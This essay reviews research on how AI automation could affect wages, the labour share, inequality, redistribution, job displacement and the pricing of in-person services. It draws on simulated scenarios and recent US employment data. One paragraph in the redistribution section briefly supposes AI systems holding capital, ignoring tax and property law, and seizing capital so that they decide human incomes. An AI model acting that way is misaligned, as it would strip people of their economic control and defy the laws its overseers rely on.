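- Above 18%, investment cannot keep up, and wages fall to the machine's level and stay there.

In this model, capital grows by 18% a year in the long run, assuming very productive machines and a lot of saving. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would stagnate once automation exceeded 5%.

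In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually collapse if machines can learn to do every task, however much people save. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Wages also collapse after a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks only people can do, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

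This is compatible with Caselli and Manning's theorem. If Korinek and Suh's economy could always get enough capital at a constant return, each newly automated task would raise wages, without limit, until the last human task was automated. Wages would then drop at once to the machine's level. Caselli and Manning assume that labour is the only input nobody can manufacture, and they accept that this would no longer hold if robots were identical to people.

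Scarce natural resources could have a similar effect without full automation. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the machine's level after 25, even though automation is no faster than it has been historically.

### Whether the labour share must fall to near zero

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end. They revive the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capital tends to accumulate among people who already own it. Critics of Piketty replied that this process had always corrected itself. According to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one, so as societies accumulated capital, its return fell fast enough to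 limit its share of income.

Trammell and Patel believe that AI changes this, because a machine that can do a person's job doesn't need a person to work with it. The old estimates come from economies in which machines needed operators, so they provide little evidence about full automation. They remain relevant to partial automation, where people still do some essential tasks.

A near-zero labour share would not necessarily mean low wages. Mookherjee and Ray point out that people can keep adding to the machines they own but cannot clone themselves. In their model, the labour share tends to zero as capital accumulates, but real wages could rise indefinitely.

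The best reason to doubt that the labour share would vanish, set out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is that some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, need people by definition. In the paper's example, consumers could get at most 10 units of wellbeing from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human-made ones, yet the labour share tends to 100%. Once machine-made goods are abundant, one more adds almost no wellbeing, so nearly all spending goes to the human-made goods.

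The essay still concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. Land, beaches and patented products would also stay scarce. Armies, lawyers and advertisers could keep adding machines, since each side wants to outdo the other. People have limited time, and might not spend it on a human performance if machines offered something much better. If the labour share did stay high, most of it could go to a few star performers.

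These arguments are about an economy far beyond any forecast for 2030, and none of them shows how quickly the labour share would fall. A scenario for the next few years should base its labour share on the amount of work that AI takes over.

### From the capital share to the share of the rich

The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners, whoever they are. To turn it into the share of a rich group, a scenario writer needs to know how much of all wages and of all capital income the group receives. If those two proportions stay the same:

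change in the group's share of income = change in the capital share × (its share of capital income − its share of wages)

Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30% of wages and 70% of capital income. In the extreme scenario, the capital share rises by about 15 points, from 40% to 55%, but the richest tenth's share of income rises by only 6 points, from 46% to 52%. If this group instead received 90% of capital income, its share of income would rise by 9 points, from 54% to 63%. If everybody owned capital in proportion to their wages, the capital share could rise to any level without making incomes less equal.

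Ownership of capital in the United States is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The coefficient for shares would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all of them in equal amounts and everyone else owned none. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

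Who gains from a rising capital share depends on the kind of capital. Rognlie (2016) traces the past rise largely to housing, and finds that capital income from other sectors fell and then rose by about the same amount. Much of the income from housing is rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. An AI boom would mostly raise company income, so more of the gains would go to shareholders than in the past. Workers whose pensions hold shares would also gain, but in proportion to their savings, which are small for many workers.

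Ownership can also become more concentrated as the boom continues. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save, and find that automation is good for growth and bad for equality. Growiec and his co-authors assume that each kind of capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now, so their model would not capture any increase in concentration.

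Market power could also keep the gains from workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* assumes competitive markets, so an AI company earns only the normal return on its computers. In the earlier example, where a new technology raised output from $100 to $105, a company that controlled the technology could charge $5 more than its costs. Workers would still get $60, however cheap and plentiful machines were. Caselli and Manning accept that wages could fall if new technology allows firms to raise their mark-ups.

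AI developers' high profits may not last, or may go to different companies. Growiec and colleagues think the share of income going to AI software may rise sharply for a while. Most of that income would go to a handful of companies, since few can afford to train the best models. But developers can copy software almost instantly, while computers and robots take time to build. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect hardware to become the bottleneck once AI can do all essential work, with nearly all income going to hardware and almost none to software. Korinek and Suh think computing capacity may earn very high returns for a while and then no more than other capital. Anyone proposing a scenario in which the owners of AI developers keep earning high profits therefore has to explain what stops competitors from driving down the price of AI.

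A high capital supply elasticity is plausible partly because investors all over the world can pay for data centres, but those investors also receive the returns. Suppose GDP would be $100 without AI. In the extreme scenario, it is about $132, and the extra capital earns roughly $26 before wear and tear. If foreigners owned all of that extra capital, most of the $32 gain would belong to them. Their investment would still raise American wages, but profits would support much less spending by rich Americans. Americans would also earn income from AI capital abroad, so the net effect depends on the difference between that income and what foreigners earn from AI capital in the United States.

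Growiec and colleagues point out that when profits go to foreign owners, inequality among a country's residents may fall, but their total income falls too.

### Redistribution as an assumption

All these figures are for income before taxes and transfers. A scenario that doesn't mention redistribution still assumes something about it, usually that governments will change little even in a transformed economy.

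*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* estimates how large a transfer would compensate cognitive workers for their losses in the extreme scenario. If GDP without AI is $100, these workers earn about $37 of it. AI reduces their total pay by 31%, or about $11.60, through lower wages and fewer jobs. Replacing that pay would take about 9% of the new GDP of $132, roughly the share of GDP that Social Security and Medicare together cost now. Capital income rises from $40 to about $73, so owners could fund the whole transfer with 16% of their income and still keep about $61.

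The transfer would restore the income of cognitive workers as a group, but the government would still have to direct more of it to people who had lost their jobs. According to the paper, transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and compensation mostly did not happen on its own in the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports.

Growiec and colleagues compare policies for an economy in which AI can do all essential work and people still own the capital. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income that they cannot sell, or a universal basic income that governments fund from capital taxes and raise in line with capital income. Both would give people a claim on the computers and robots that earn nearly all the income. Basic capital would also make ownership more equal, whereas a basic income funded by capital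 taxes would give owners a reason to move their capital abroad or lobby against higher payments.

A tax on AI use, sometimes called a token tax, could reduce inequality at first, but it would raise less revenue as AI software's share of income shrank. Taxes on consumption would help more than a token tax, but less reliably than taxes on capital. The framework leaves out how people and firms would respond to each policy, so the comparison shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

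That comparison does not apply if AI systems come to control capital. Growiec and colleagues discuss this case only briefly. Income that an AI system kept would be lost to people, just as profits paid to foreigners are lost to a country's residents. Inequality among humans could then fall while their share of the economy shrank. A consumption tax might fail because an AI system could spend its income on more computers and robots instead of consumer goods and services. Governments would then have to tax capital directly, which would work only while AI systems obeyed tax and property law. If they seized the capital, they would decide how much income humans received, and redistribution policy would be irrelevant.

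## Moving displaced workers into other jobs

Workers whose tasks AI takes over may stay in their field at lower pay, find different work or find none, and a fall in the labour share does not determine which. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and their co-authors, simulates this process month by month with a model that sorts American workers into two groups.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of workers. The rest include builders, cooks, drivers, cleaners, mechanics and care assistants. The split follows official job categories, so doctors, nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers, although they do much of their work in person.

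### How the model moves workers

Each month, the simulation goes through these steps:

1. AI takes over some cognitive work, so employers need fewer cognitive workers. The economy as a whole produces more, which raises demand for workers in other occupations.
2. Employers in cognitive occupations stop replacing people who quit. If that is not enough, they lay people off.
3. People who have left a job look for work in both groups, but have much less success outside their old one.
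4. Employers in other occupations advertise only some of the extra jobs they want to fill.
5. Pay in cognitive occupations moves part of the way down towards the level at which employers would want to hire every cognitive worker.

Unemployment rises when people lose cognitive jobs faster than they find work in other occupations. The paper's formula implies that if workers could switch instantly, cognitive occupations in the substantial scenario would employ about 5% fewer people by 2030 than before AI, and other occupations about 8% more. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations would employ 23% fewer people and other occupations 39% more.

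Cognitive employment can decline moderately without layoffs. In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers quit each month. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% over three and a half years, or about 0.1% a month, so employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing some of the workers who quit. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5%, an average of almost 0.6% a month, and most of the fall comes after 2027. Employers then have to lay people off, especially since workers quit less often when jobs are hard to find.

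### Three settings that decide how many people lose work

The search discount measures how much harder it is to find a job in the other group. At 0.17, an hour spent looking there is about as effective as ten minutes of looking in a worker's old group, if both are hiring at the same rate.

The authors estimated that value from American survey data for 2010 to 2019. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job, 19% found it in the other group, which is odds of 19 to 81. In the opposite direction, 11% crossed over, odds of 11 to 89. If one group was hiring faster than the other, that would raise one of these odds and lower the other by the same factor, so multiplying them cancels the difference:

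search discount = √(19/81 × 11/89) = 0.17

The modest scenario uses this figure. The other two use 0.08 and 0.04, which are judgements. Among those who find jobs, 10% of managers and professionals cross over, compared with 28% of sales and office workers, and a discount based on managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. The authors also expect crossing over to be harder when many people attempt it at once and employers have not yet created the jobs. In their survey of American adults, the median answer was that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with a normal search of three months. This corresponds to a discount of 0.064.

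*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, gives some outside support for a low value. It estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. But McKinsey expects people to move in a different direction than the Anthropic Institute model does. Most of the declining jobs in McKinsey's projections are low-paid jobs in office support, retail and transport, and the growing ones include management, which the Anthropic Institute model puts in the shrinking group.

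Each month, employers in other occupations advertise for a share of the workers they are missing. This share, called the posting speed, is 10% in the modest scenario, 25% in the substantial one and 50% in the extreme one. It represents the limits on how fast firms can recruit and train people. These figures are pure assumptions. The extreme scenario combines the hardest search with the fastest posting, so the two settings partly offset each other. Unemployment in that scenario would be higher if employers were also slow to advertise.

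Pay for cognitive work can differ from the level that would keep everyone employed. Wage rigidity is the share of that gap that remains after a year. At 0, pay adjusts immediately, while at 0.9 it takes about seven years to close half the gap.

Economists have no agreed value for wage rigidity. Employers rarely cut the nominal pay of people who keep their jobs, so real pay falls mostly through inflation, which suggests a figure near 0.9. Pay for new hires is much more flexible, and displaced workers who find another job typically earn 10% to 20% less. All three scenarios use 0.5, partly because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, when the economic shock was large and obvious.

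The table shows the two settings that vary between scenarios and the results at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed, per month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
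| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, overall unemployment would be 3.8%. Even the substantial scenario raises it by less than a percentage point, which an ordinary slowdown could also do. The extreme scenario raises it above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate was close to 10%.

Most of the difference between the two scenarios comes from how many people the other occupations absorb. In the substantial scenario, these occupations add about seven jobs for every ten that cognitive occupations lose. In the extreme scenario, they add fewer than four. By 2030 they have about 13% more workers than they would have had without AI, a third of the increase employers would want if workers could move freely.

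### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The authors reran the extreme scenario with different values for wage rigidity and left everything else unchanged:

| Wage rigidity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive pay, relative to the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
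| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | 36.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 29.2% |

With fully flexible pay, almost nobody loses a job, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. With very rigid pay, nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, but those who keep their jobs lose no pay. The same AI could therefore lead to mass unemployment or to full employment at much lower pay, depending on how flexible pay is, which nobody has measured well.

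Flexible pay saves jobs but reduces cognitive workers' total pay more, to about 43% below the no-AI path when pay rigidity is 0, compared with about 27% below when it is 0.9. The fall is larger because tasks are complements in the model, so employers hire relatively few extra people when pay is cut. Household spending also depends on whether the loss is spread across millions of people as a pay cut or falls on a smaller number who lose their whole wage.

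The 42% figure is probably too high. When pay is flexible, other occupations go from paying the same as cognitive ones to paying almost three times as much. Many accountants would presumably leave for such a large raise, but in the model they do not, because the quit rate depends on how easy it is to find a job and not on what other jobs pay.

In the substantial scenario the choice matters far less. Raising rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases cognitive unemployment from 4.5% to 5.4%.

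### New tasks

Displaced workers can stay in their field if AI also creates new work there. In the model, new tasks appear only in cognitive occupations, and employers can immediately staff them with people who already work in those occupations.

In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks, and the paper's formula implies that cognitive occupations would eventually have to shrink by about 23%. If AI had the same abilities but created one new task for every two it automated, they would have to shrink by about 10%. If it created one for every task it automated, they would hardly shrink at all. The assumption about new tasks therefore affects employment about as much as the assumptions about AI's abilities.

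This assumption is also one of the hardest to defend with evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical estimates cover technologies that could not learn the new tasks themselves. If a person can learn a new office task in a month, AI might be able to do it by the following year. But nobody in 1990 could have listed the office jobs of 2020, so a writer's failure to think of new tasks is poor evidence that none will appear.

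HR Dive describes scenarios for 2032 from Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, in which AI could create new tasks, make people more productive in their existing roles, or replace some of their tasks. In scenarios where replacement dominates, unemployment reaches as much as 21.2% in the information sector, 11.8% in finance and 10.7% in business services.

### Lost experience and changing jobs

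In the Anthropic Institute model, everyone in a group earns the same, and anyone who changes groups immediately earns the new group's pay. In the extreme scenario, a former office worker who becomes an electrician therefore earns about 50% more than colleagues who stayed in office work. In reality, someone who changed careers would lose the value of years of experience and start near the bottom of a new trade. The model omits this loss, as the authors acknowledge, and so understates the cost of displacement.

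The model also does not include robots. If machines took over much construction or kitchen work, the occupations that are supposed to absorb office workers would start losing jobs too. This is largely why the model stops at 2030.

Another simplification probably makes unemployment too high. In the model, everyone who changes groups must first be unemployed, and young people enter each group in proportion to its size. Historically, much of the adjustment has come from older workers leaving the labour force and new workers choosing other fields. This adjustment may be slow, since Hiring Lab expects new graduates to stay mostly within their areas of study, which are often those most exposed to AI.

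Treating each occupation as a single kind of work also hides how automation changes the jobs that survive. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Suppose a legal assistant spends half the day formatting documents and half finding relevant cases. If AI does the formatting, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and it pays more. If AI finds the cases, almost anyone can do the remaining work, so pay falls.

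Employment tends to move in the opposite direction from wages. Removing an occupation's expert tasks opens it to people who could not have done it before, while removing the easy tasks shuts some people out. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in American occupations over about four decades. In the same scenario, AI can therefore raise the pay of senior lawyers and lead law firms to stop hiring beginners, because beginners often learn by doing the easy tasks.

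### Missing office jobs

Recent employment data show fewer American office jobs than past trends would predict. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. As Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe it, the researchers extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present. This predicted about 33.4 million jobs, but there were only 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million or about 4.5%. (This is a much narrower group than the model's cognitive occupations.)

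White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon projected forward the 1.9% annual job growth of 2015 to 2019 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. By early 2026 these industries were about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend. Part of the difference between estimates comes from counting a somewhat different set of jobs, and part from the later starting point, which leaves out the financial crisis. Growth of 1.9% a year would have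 been hard to maintain anyway, since the labour force grows by only about 0.3% a year.

The researchers who produced the lower estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Levanon doubts that over-hiring was the main cause. The information sector, which is closest to the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of his gap, and white-collar employment returned to its trend in late 2022 without exceeding it. He also argues that a temporary disturbance should have faded by now, but the gap is still widening.

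These objections to the over-hiring explanation are reasonable, but they do not establish that AI is responsible. The gap between employment and a rising trend widens whenever employment grows more slowly than the trend, whatever the cause. The timing also weakens the case for AI, because white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it. AI may explain more of the later shortfall than of the initial decline.

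AI could also reduce hiring without replacing workers. Economists who spoke to S&P Global (2025) doubted that it was replacing many yet. One suggested that companies, hoping to need fewer people later, were spending so much on AI that they might be hiring less now. Jobs lost for this reason could come back if the investment disappointed.

Besides making cash payments, the government could use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants it to create such jobs, according to Irwin and Brown. In the model, this would raise the posting speed, at least for care jobs.

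### Young workers in exposed jobs

Comparing workers of different ages in the same occupations is a better test than extending a trend, because many changes in the economy affect young and old alike. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with payroll records from ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

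Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

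Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. Employment declined most in jobs where people mainly use AI to complete tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly work alongside AI, especially for older workers.

The effect on total employment is still small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them were in exposed jobs, so the shortfall is roughly 1% of all jobs. Overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the sample.

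Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and 15.2 after adjusting for remote work. It also persisted when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, which counts against the idea that it merely reflects over-hiring by technology companies.

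Education is a more serious problem. The difference fell to 9.1 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too reduced it to 8.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Something else may have reduced demand for young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which favours AI as an explanation.

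Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. By November 2022 their relative positions had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic levels, so the later decline was not just a return to normal. But the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers describe the results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

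*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, shows a similar pattern in government records. It compares employment of workers aged 22 to 24 across combinations of industry and state. In the 20% of combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But the drop in hiring began immediately, which again seems too early for AI to have been the main cause at first.

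Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records and compared chatbot users with non-users. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or working hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but little of that gain reached their pay.

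The Danish and American results are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly measured the earnings and hours of people who already had jobs, and experienced Americans in occupations exposed to AI have not lost ground either. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, when AI systems were much less capable of working alone. Only newer Danish data on first jobs could show whether young Danes have since had the same difficulty as young Americans.

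The American data so far resemble the early stage of the Anthropic Institute's model, in which employers stop filling vacancies before they lay people off. It is too early to tell which of the model's three scenarios is under way, because they differ little until after 2027. The model also does not separate workers by age, so it spreads the losses evenly across cognitive workers, when in practice beginners seem to be bearing most of them.

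Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay, which is a hint that wages are rigid. If that continued as AI took over more work, a rigidity above 0.5 would be more realistic, and the extreme scenario would have more than 20% unemployment among cognitive workers, with little change in pay for those still employed. But employers might respond differently to a much larger shock, and a shortage of entry-level jobs is too little evidence to show how they would treat experienced staff.

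## Pricing services that people deliver in person

K-shaped scenarios usually assume that AI makes in-person services, such as home care, repairs and haircuts, more expensive relative to everything else. Their prices can rise because productivity in these services grows slowly or because people who have become richer spend more on them. How much prices rise depends on how easily other workers can move into service jobs.

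### The Baumol effect

A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1960, yet hairdressers earn much more, because salons compete for staff with employers whose productivity has grown. Salons cover the higher wages by charging customers more. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in the 1960s.

Suppose 100 people work in an economy, 50 making goods and 50 providing services, and each produces one unit a year. Labour is the only input, and people can change jobs freely, so everyone earns the same wage. Each goods worker then becomes able to produce two units a year, while each service worker still produces one.

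A unit of goods now takes half a year of work and a unit of services still takes a full year, so services cost twice as much as goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling the relative price lowers the quantity of services relative to goods by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Spending on services relative to goods therefore rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.41:

services' share of spending = 1.41 ÷ (1 + 1.41) = 59%

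The share of services was 50% before. About 59 people now provide services, and the other 41 make 83 units of goods. If goods and services were close substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, the share of services would instead fall to 33%.

People in this economy consume more goods and services than before. A year's pay buys twice as many goods and the same amount of services. Services have become more expensive relative to goods but not relative to wages, so they are harder to afford only for people whose incomes have not kept up with wages.

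The shift towards services also slows growth. If productivity grows by 4% a year in goods and not at all in services, and each accounts for half of spending, productivity in the whole economy grows by 2% a year. Once goods productivity has doubled, after about 18 years, overall growth has fallen to 1.7%. After another doubling, it is 1.3%.

### What richer people buy

People also change what they buy as they get richer. A product's income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for it rises when income rises by 1%. If this elasticity is above one, the product takes up a larger share of people's budgets as their incomes rise.

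Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used an American household survey covering 1999 to 2010 to estimate how spending on different categories changes with a household's total spending. When an average household's total spending rises by 10%, it spends 3.7% more on food at home, 8.3% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services. The estimates were similar for households above and below the median income, so demand for services does not seem to weaken as people get richer.

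Their model separates the effect of prices from that of income:

change in log (services spending ÷ goods spending) = (1 − σ) × change in log relative price + (1 − σ) × (ε − 1) × change in log real consumption

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ε measures how strongly demand for services responds to income compared with demand for manufactured goods. In the American data, σ is about 0.26 and ε about 1.65. With these values, spending on services relative to manufactured goods rises by 67% when the relative price of services doubles, and by 40% when real consumption doubles.

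Comin and his co-authors also applied the model to 39 countries since the Second World War to explain why workers moved from farms to factories and then into services. For services relative to manufacturing, price changes alone account for 27% of the variation over time that the model predicts within countries, and income changes alone account for 84%. These add up to more than 100% because the effects are not independent. Subtracting the price effect from 100% leaves 73% for income, and the same method leaves 98% for agriculture relative to manufacturing. For income's share, the economist Alex Imas cites a figure of over 75%, and Comin gives over 90% in Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy*.

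These are all shares of the variation that the model explains, which is only 57% of the total variation in services employment relative to manufacturing. In the richer countries of the OECD, the share for prices is 36%. Timo Boppart, using a different model of demand, found that prices and income mattered about equally in the United States.

These results may not hold for in-person services, because the survey's "services" include housing, utilities and television subscriptions, which don't require anyone to be present. The income elasticity also approaches one as services take up more of the budget. In the cross-country estimates, it was only 1.04 for the Netherlands in 2000.

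In the Baumol example, the relative price of services depends only on how much work each product takes, so higher demand leads more people to provide services without raising their relative price. Income effects raise prices when the supply of service workers cannot keep up, for instance because training takes years or a licensing board limits entry. A high income elasticity is therefore better evidence that service jobs will grow than that service prices will rise.

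Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, traced the labour behind about 400 American products, including the work of suppliers, and matched it to household spending from 1980 to 2015. Throughout that period, richer households spent a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive products. A country's labour share should therefore rise as it gets richer, if nothing else changes.

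The labour share has fallen since the early 1980s. Before then, equipment prices fell by about 3% a year relative to consumer prices, and richer customers shifted their spending in a way that raised demand for labour enough to offset firms' purchases of machines. After that, equipment prices fell by about 6% a year, and firms replaced labour faster than richer customers added to the demand for it. If AI makes machines even cheaper, or useful for more jobs, the same could happen again on a larger scale.

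K-shaped growth can raise demand for some low-paid workers. Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2026), in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, note that the products richer people favour use a lot of high-skilled and low-skilled labour and relatively little middle-skilled labour. In their model, changes in household incomes explain 42% of the relative wage gains of high-skilled American workers between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of those of low-skilled workers. The 210% figure means that income changes alone would have raised low-skilled workers' relative wages by more than twice as much as they actually rose, so other forces must have held them down. About a quarter of the effect came from incomes becoming more unequal, and the rest from higher average income.

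An AI boom that enriched shareholders would presumably add to demand for cleaners, cooks and nannies in the same way. Demand for high-skilled workers is less likely to follow this pattern, because rich people could buy legal or financial advice from AI.

### Whether buyers will insist on a human

In-person services have so far needed people because machines could not do the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that many of these services would keep their human workers even if machines could do the work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as live music, handmade furniture, nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality.

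A job can belong to the relational sector even if AI does most of it. Suppose AI handles a doctor's paperwork and works out the diagnosis, but patients will pay extra to hear it from a person who can comfort them. The doctor's job would survive because of that one task.

Imas argues that people want things partly because others want them and cannot have them. This desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison, so spending on it should keep growing with income. Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested this idea by telling participants that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get a product. The amount people were willing to pay for the same product roughly doubled. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no information about the product's quality.

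A second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, connects this to AI. People bid real money for art prints that they believed either a person or an AI had made, and that existed either as a single copy or as one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and that of AI-made prints by 21%. Imas concludes that buyers see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. (In a later conversation, Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which is stronger than the 21% in the essay.)

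These results show that AI involvement weakens the appeal of owning something rare. They are less relevant to nurses and childcare workers, whom few people hire for their rarity. Both percentages come from comparing one copy with many, so they do not measure how much more people would pay for human care than for equally good machine care.

Imas also relies on spending data. In the United States in 2022, the highest-income fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Relational services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those jobs exist because no machine can do them, so we cannot tell from their number how many customers would insist on a person if they had the choice.

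Starbucks offers some evidence that customers value being served by people. The company automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats had persuaded more customers to stay. The seats could have had this effect without more baristas, though, and one company's change of strategy cannot show how much customers valued the human service.

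### Trammell's reply

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch, agrees that the rich spend more than the poor on human performances and handmade things, but he disagrees with Imas about what this implies for the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that the same was true in the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, but they still spend almost nothing on human performers.

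Trammell's explanation is that technical progress not only cuts prices and raises incomes but also creates new things to buy, most of them produced by machines. Comparing rich and poor people today shows how spending changes with income when everyone chooses from the same products, but a richer society will choose from different ones. An American who earns $40,000 today is as rich as someone with many times the average income in medieval England, but nobody could have predicted the American's budget by studying what medieval lords bought.

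In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell makes the argument at greater length and imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on songs, since a song always needs a singer. A thousand years later, songs still account for a tiny part of spending. People did tire of acquiring more horses, but inventors gave them new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

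Soft drinks illustrate how new products can erode the value of something scarce. The Coca-Cola Company controls the supply of Coke and can keep it as scarce as it likes. If the only alternative had been ever more 7Up, people would have tired of 7Up and Coke's share of spending would have risen. Instead, other companies kept inventing new drinks, and the original Coke's share of American soft-drink sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Trammell sees human labour in the same position as Coke, but worse off because intelligent machines would invent the new products.

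Trammell reads Hubmer's results in the same way. The products within each of that study's categories change over time, and the new ones have tended to use more capital than those they replaced. This would explain how the labour share could fall even though richer people favour labour-intensive products at any given moment.

Imas answers that craftsmen declined because household budgets were tight. When a factory could make a shirt at a tiny fraction of the old cost, most households bought the cheap shirt because they had other needs to meet. Once machines have met those needs, people may turn back to human work. Imas also makes a more modest claim than the one Trammell's argument addresses, that relational services could still employ a substantial part of the population even if labour's share of income fell.

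The historical growth of human services fits both views, because it has occurred mainly where machines could not do the work. Trammell accepts that machines have not replaced people in haircuts, nursing and teaching, but attributes this to human abilities that no machine had. Nobody has yet observed what happens to demand for human services when a machine does the work just as well and the only difference is that the provider is human.

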